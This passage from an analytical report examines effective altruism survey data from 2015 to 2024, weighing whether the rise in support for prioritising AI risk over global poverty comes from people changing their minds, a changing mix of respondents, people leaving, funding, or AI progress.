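Some evidence supports the complaint that the engagement scale favours people who have EA jobs or attend EA events, and so puts committed supporters of poverty work in the lower group. In 2019, 74% of respondents at the highest level had attended an EA Global conference, compared with almost nobody at the mild and moderate levels. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people living near London or San Francisco, where conferences were more frequent, could reach the upper levels more easily. EA jobs were also more often in AI risk than in global health. In the 2024 survey, 42% of respondents doing direct EA work worked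 on AI risk and 19% on global health, according to figures shared by David Moss, one of the researchers, though respondents could name more than one cause.

Moss agrees that the definition probably explains part of the gap. His team did not design the scale, and he criticises it for mixing several things in each level, such as what people read, what they do and how often they apply EA principles. But he doubts it misplaces many serious donors. Those who feel the top level doesn't describe them should still fit the fourth, which also counts as highly engaged, because the third describes much weaker engagement.

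Moss also replies that people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge (a promise to donate a share of their income) lean towards longtermist causes too. This is a good reply because the pledge has nothing to do with having an EA job. It is weaker as evidence about pledgers in general, since someone who pledged to fight poverty and then had little contact with the movement might never see the survey.

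The 2018 comparisons are also evidence that the scale did not create the gap, because Forum members already favoured AI risk before the scale was used. But Forum membership is another sign of participation in the community. There is good evidence that people who participate more favour AI risk more, but it is much less clear whether the same is true of people who are more dedicated to doing good.

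### The "longtermist" label and what respondents believe

The labels "longtermist" and "neartermist" are a poor guide to people's motives, and some readers object to them for other reasons too. One feared that dividing causes this way would harden a division in the movement that the data did not justify.

Moss replied that treating every cause separately would hide how strongly these ratings correlate. He considered the labels imperfect but established, and noted that "existential risk" would leave out other work on the long-term future. He suspected the two sides differ more over evidence and uncertainty than over the importance of future people.

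In the 2024 wave, people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much of the budget to the longtermist heading. This is weak evidence about their motives, because the heading explicitly included global catastrophic risks. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe in the next decade would naturally choose it.

The survey's questions about beliefs are more useful here. The responses in 2022 included:

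| Statement, in substance | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if this makes it likelier that I have no impact | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value comes from digital or other non-biological minds | 27% | 43% |
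| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |
| It is more than 10% likely that ants have experiences such as pain | 56% | 17% |

People who agreed with one of the first four statements tended to agree with the other three. The researchers compared each person's average agreement with the four to a score for how far that person leaned towards longtermist causes. The score is the average rating of AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, minus the average rating of global poverty and mental health. The correlation was 0.55, so average agreement with the four statements accounts for around 30% of the variation in the score.

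The statement about the long-term future alone had a correlation of 0.457 with the score, which gives some support for using the word "longtermist". But comfort with low-probability interventions predicted the score about equally well, as Moss's explanation would suggest. The four beliefs were also much more strongly associated with higher ratings for AI risk than for biosecurity or nuclear security. Beliefs about ants mainly predicted support for animal welfare.

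Highly engaged respondents agreed more with all four statements, so differences in beliefs may explain some of the gap between the engagement groups. Because the regressions on causes did not include beliefs, they can't show how much of the gap would remain between people with the same views. The correlation also doesn't show whether people support AI work because they accept these ideas or pick up the ideas from others who work on AI.

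Agreement with longtermism fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, so growing acceptance of it can't explain the rise in ratings of AI risk. The other answers also changed only slightly, with respondents becoming more likely to accept the statements about ants and digital minds and less likely to favour deferring to experts.

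## Whether people changed their minds or the respondents changed

Support for prioritising AI risk may have risen partly because the mix of respondents changed, rather than because people changed their minds. Newcomers might care more about AI than earlier members did, people who favoured other causes might leave or stop answering, or the survey might reach more of the highly engaged members. More than one of these could be true.

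### The same people in 2015 and 2017

The most direct evidence that individuals changed their minds comes from 184 people who answered both the 2015 and the 2017 survey. Hurford and Barnett (2017) counted how many of them had moved a cause into or out of the highest ratings. Their percentages convert to these numbers of people:

| Rating that people gave or stopped giving | Moved in | Moved out | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
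|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk: top or near-top | 36 | 7 | 0.00001 |
| AI risk: top | 24 | 13 | 0.10 |
| Global poverty: top or near-top | 9 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Global poverty: top | 11 | 35 | 0.0005 |

The last column was calculated for this report from Hurford and Barnett's counts, using McNemar's test, a standard test for before-and-after answers from the same people. The test counts only people who crossed the line between the top two ratings and the rest. If there were no general drift, each of them would be equally likely to move in either direction. For AI risk, 43 people crossed the line, and 36 of them moved towards AI. Without a general drift, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 110,000 tries.

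The fall in "top priority" ratings for poverty is also too large to put down to chance. But at least 18 of the 35 people who stopped giving poverty the top rating still rated it near-top, because only 17 people moved it out of the top two ratings. Nine moved it into the top two, and a split of 17 to 9 could easily be chance. With so few people, though, the change in the share rating poverty in the top two could be anything from a net loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 1.

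Among people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, the share giving poverty the top rating fell by 13 percentage points. Among all respondents, it rose slightly, from 37% to about 41%. If both figures are right, people who answered only in 2017 must have been keener on poverty than those who answered only in 2015, and the changing mix of respondents hid a shift in individual opinion. The oddities in the 2017 data make this less certain.

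The 184 are a small, selected group, about 6% of everyone who took the 2015 survey. They had stayed in touch with the movement for two years, kept the same email address and were willing to answer twice. More seriously, people's chances of being matched may depend on how their views changed. Someone who lost confidence in AI work and gradually left effective altruism would not appear in the 2017 data, so the split of 36 to 7 may exaggerate the shift among 2015 respondents. The split is good evidence that some people changed their minds about AI, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many did.

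### What people remembered in 2019

About ten times as many people, 1,944, answered the 2019 question about earlier priorities. Rethink Priorities found that 42% of them had most prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Global poverty made up 57% of the earlier causes in the answers that the researchers coded, and climate change made up 11%.

Respondents weren't asked what they had switched to, so the researchers looked at their current answers. Just over half of those who had switched chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area. Their ratings of individual causes were more scattered. AI risk was the most common current top priority among those who had started with poverty or animal welfare, but most of them had switched to other causes.

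Poverty is such a common earlier cause partly because so many people started there. Rethink Priorities' percentages, when combined, imply that about 990 of the 1,944 people began with poverty. They were somewhat more likely to switch than people who started with another cause (about 47% against 37%), but the bigger difference is that far more people left poverty (about 465) than switched to it (about 100). These rough counts assume that the broad area people chose was their real favourite, which it sometimes wasn't.

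Because the answers rely on memory, someone who now works on AI may recall a passing interest in malaria charities as a firm priority, or may forget the interest altogether. The question also misses smaller changes. A person who kept poverty first but raised their rating of AI risk from 2 to 4 would correctly answer that their main cause had not changed. The question also did not reach anyone who had moved from AI risk to poverty and then left effective altruism, so switching between causes may have been less one-sided than it appears from the answers.

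Time in the movement made little difference to whether people had switched causes. Those who had switched had been involved for 3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for those who hadn't. Most people had not switched, regardless of the year they joined. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to have switched.

### Newcomers and veterans

In 2017 Hurford and Barnett compared veterans, who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, with newcomers, who had learned about it later. About half of the veterans thought AI risk deserved a top or near-top rating. Newcomers were less supportive, whereas one would expect them to be more supportive if they were behind the rise of AI risk. Most veterans also rated poverty that highly, but they were less likely to do so than newcomers.

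The difference between veterans and newcomers could mean that people join caring about poverty and shift toward AI risk as they learn more. Hurford and Barnett thought their data suggested something like this for AI risk, but were less sure about poverty, because newcomers in the 2015 survey had been *less* favourable to poverty as a cause than veterans. That gap may have reversed within two years because more poverty supporters joined after 2015. Veterans may also have become less favourable to the cause, as the matched respondents did, or the poverty supporters among them may have left.

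Rethink Priorities found in 2018 that the year a person first heard of effective altruism made no substantial difference to most cause ratings once other characteristics were held constant. More recent arrivals did rate climate change and mental health slightly higher. Its explanation for the contrast with 2017 is that newer members were less likely to belong to LessWrong or the EA Forum, and that this membership, rather than when they had joined, was associated with different priorities.

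That explanation doesn't rule out an effect of time. If people join the Forum after a few years and the discussions there change their priorities, then in a model that holds Forum membership constant, the change will appear as an effect of the Forum and the years will look unimportant.

In the 2022 regressions, people who had joined more recently gave slightly higher ratings to most causes, but not animal welfare, so they didn't lean specifically towards AI. In both 2022 and 2024, the year a person joined was less informative than how involved they were. In the 2020 data, among people who had joined in the same year, more engaged respondents leaned more towards longtermist causes, while cohorts with the same level of engagement differed relatively little.

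These weak cohort differences are evidence that newcomers were not the main cause of the shift. If veterans had kept their 2015 priorities and newcomers had brought all the added support for work on AI risk, the year people joined would strongly predict how they rate AI risk. It doesn't, so support has probably also risen among the older cohorts, either because their members changed their minds or because the less supportive ones left.

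Changes in recruitment could have pushed priorities in either direction. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours rose from 3–5% in the first two surveys to about 16% in 2024. In 2018, people who had got involved through 80,000 Hours were more likely to put AI risk first. But the share who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, whose members favour AI risk even more clearly, fell from 39% in 2014 to under 10% in 2024.

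### The growing share of highly engaged respondents

The rise in the highly engaged share of respondents, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, must have raised support for longtermist causes to some extent. If the share of each group favouring only longtermist causes stays fixed at its 2022 level (47% of the highly engaged and 26% of the less engaged), the overall share would be:

with the 2019 mix: 0.44 × 47% + 0.56 × 26% = 35.2%

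with the 2022 mix: 0.55 × 47% + 0.45 × 26% = 37.6%

The change in the mix adds about 2 points.

The change in the share of highly engaged respondents can't account for most of the rise in support for AI risk either, even on unrealistic assumptions. If every highly engaged respondent rated AI risk top or near-top and none of the less engaged respondents did, raising the highly engaged share by 11 points would raise support for AI risk by 11 points. Support actually rose by more than 20 points between 2019 and 2024. The researchers also found that ratings of AI risk rose within both engagement groups between 2019 and 2022, which a change in the groups' relative sizes could not cause.

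After 2022 the balance seems to have stayed where it was. In 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents and 11.7% of less engaged ones gave full-time work on an impactful cause as their main way of doing good. The figure for everyone was 28.7%. Those three numbers fit together only if about 55% of respondents were highly engaged:

(28.7 − 11.7) ÷ (42.4 − 11.7) = 0.55

Other 2024 questions that the researchers split by engagement give almost the same result. So a larger share of highly engaged respondents explains almost none of the further rise in AI ratings from 2022 to 2024.

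### People who left

The mix can also change within each engagement group, if people who favour poverty leave and people who favour AI stay. The three-quarters of trackable 2022 respondents who are missing from the 2024 data may still be involved in effective altruism, but have skipped the survey or given a different email address. Researchers could find only 27% of the people who gave an address in 2017 again a year later. They also compared how many people in each survey reported joining in a given year, and estimated that around 60% of members were still involved after four or five years. They trusted this estimate more than the one based on email addresses.

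Some people leave because they disagree about causes. In 2019, among respondents who explained why their interest in effective altruism had declined, about 12% said their causes didn't match the movement's, often complaining that one cause had come to dominate. Only being too busy was a more common reason. In 2022, respondents who leaned towards longtermist causes were more satisfied with the community and more likely to expect to be in it three years later, though the correlation between leaning longtermist and expecting to stay was a modest 0.29. By 2024, respondents' expectations of staying hardly varied with how they rated AI risk or poverty.

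Departures alone could explain the rise in support for prioritizing AI risk only if supporters left far less often than everyone else. Take 100 respondents in 2019, of whom about 45 rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. Suppose that 60 of the 100 remain five years later, nobody changes their mind and nobody new joins. For support to reach 70%, 42 of the remaining 60 must be supporters. Only 3 of the 45 supporters (7%) would then have left, compared with 37 of the 55 others (67%).

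A gap that large is hard to reconcile with a modest correlation in 2022 and almost none for AI risk in 2024. If so many people who were lukewarm about AI had left, the share of respondents rating poverty top or near-top would probably have fallen too, but it held steady. Selective dropout has probably contributed to the rise but is unlikely to be the main cause. However, people who answer a survey are a poor source on those who left, and their expectations of staying may turn out to be wrong.

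The matched answers from 2022 and 2024 have helped settle a similar dispute about politics. When the share of left-wing respondents fell, a reader suggested that they had quit over the movement's scandals. David Moss found that left-wing respondents were about as likely to disappear from the data as centrists (77% against 74%), and that 27% of the left-wing respondents he could follow now described themselves as centre-left. The fall was largely due to people changing their answers. This isn't direct evidence about which causes people favour, but it is a reason not to assume that a group has left because its share has fallen.

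### What might have changed people's minds

Even if many people changed their minds, the surveys contain little evidence about why. The 2019 question covered whether people had switched causes and which one they had started with, but not what persuaded them.

One common explanation is that people come to the movement for evidence-based charity, then encounter the arguments about AI and find them convincing. Respondents in 2022 and 2024 tended to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities, and highly engaged people are more likely both to have switched causes and to favour AI risk. But the same pattern of engagement would appear if sceptics of AI work never became highly engaged. A reader of the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest because they thought the movement was replacing concrete help with speculation. Moss agreed that such departures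 could explain part of the link between engagement and longtermist causes.

In 2018 Rethink Priorities found that people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours rated AI risk, biosecurity and cause prioritisation higher, and poverty and climate change lower. People who had changed career because of effective altruism also rated AI risk higher and poverty lower. The coaching may have persuaded the people who received it, or people already worried about AI may have been more likely to ask for it, since 80,000 Hours was known for recommending work on AI risk. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and the coaching wasn't assigned at random.

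Funding may also have played a part. The commenter who pointed out how much movement-building money goes to longtermist work wanted the researchers to adjust support for each cause by the money spent promoting it, and expected poverty to come out on top. Moss agreed that dividing by the funding ratio would put poverty ahead on almost every measure. Longtermist causes had received perhaps three or four times as much of this money, while their lead in the survey was at most about two to one, or nearer four to one among the highly engaged.

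He doubted that the adjustment made sense, though. Doubling the money spent on a cause is unlikely to double its support, and much of the spending on movement-building isn't meant to change members' priorities. He also noted that funders respond to opinion in the movement as well as shaping it. These are good reasons not to divide by a funding ratio, but money may still have had a large effect. To measure that effect, one would need to know which respondents had been to events or read material that the funding paid for, and what they thought beforehand.

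Progress in AI is another plausible influence. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, midway through that year's survey, so most of the public alarm about AI that followed fell between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. An outside influence would also explain how ratings of AI risk could rise while agreement with longtermism slipped. But the alarm after ChatGPT can't explain the whole shift, because the matched respondents were already moving towards AI between 2015 and 2017, and average ratings rose between 2019 and 2022.
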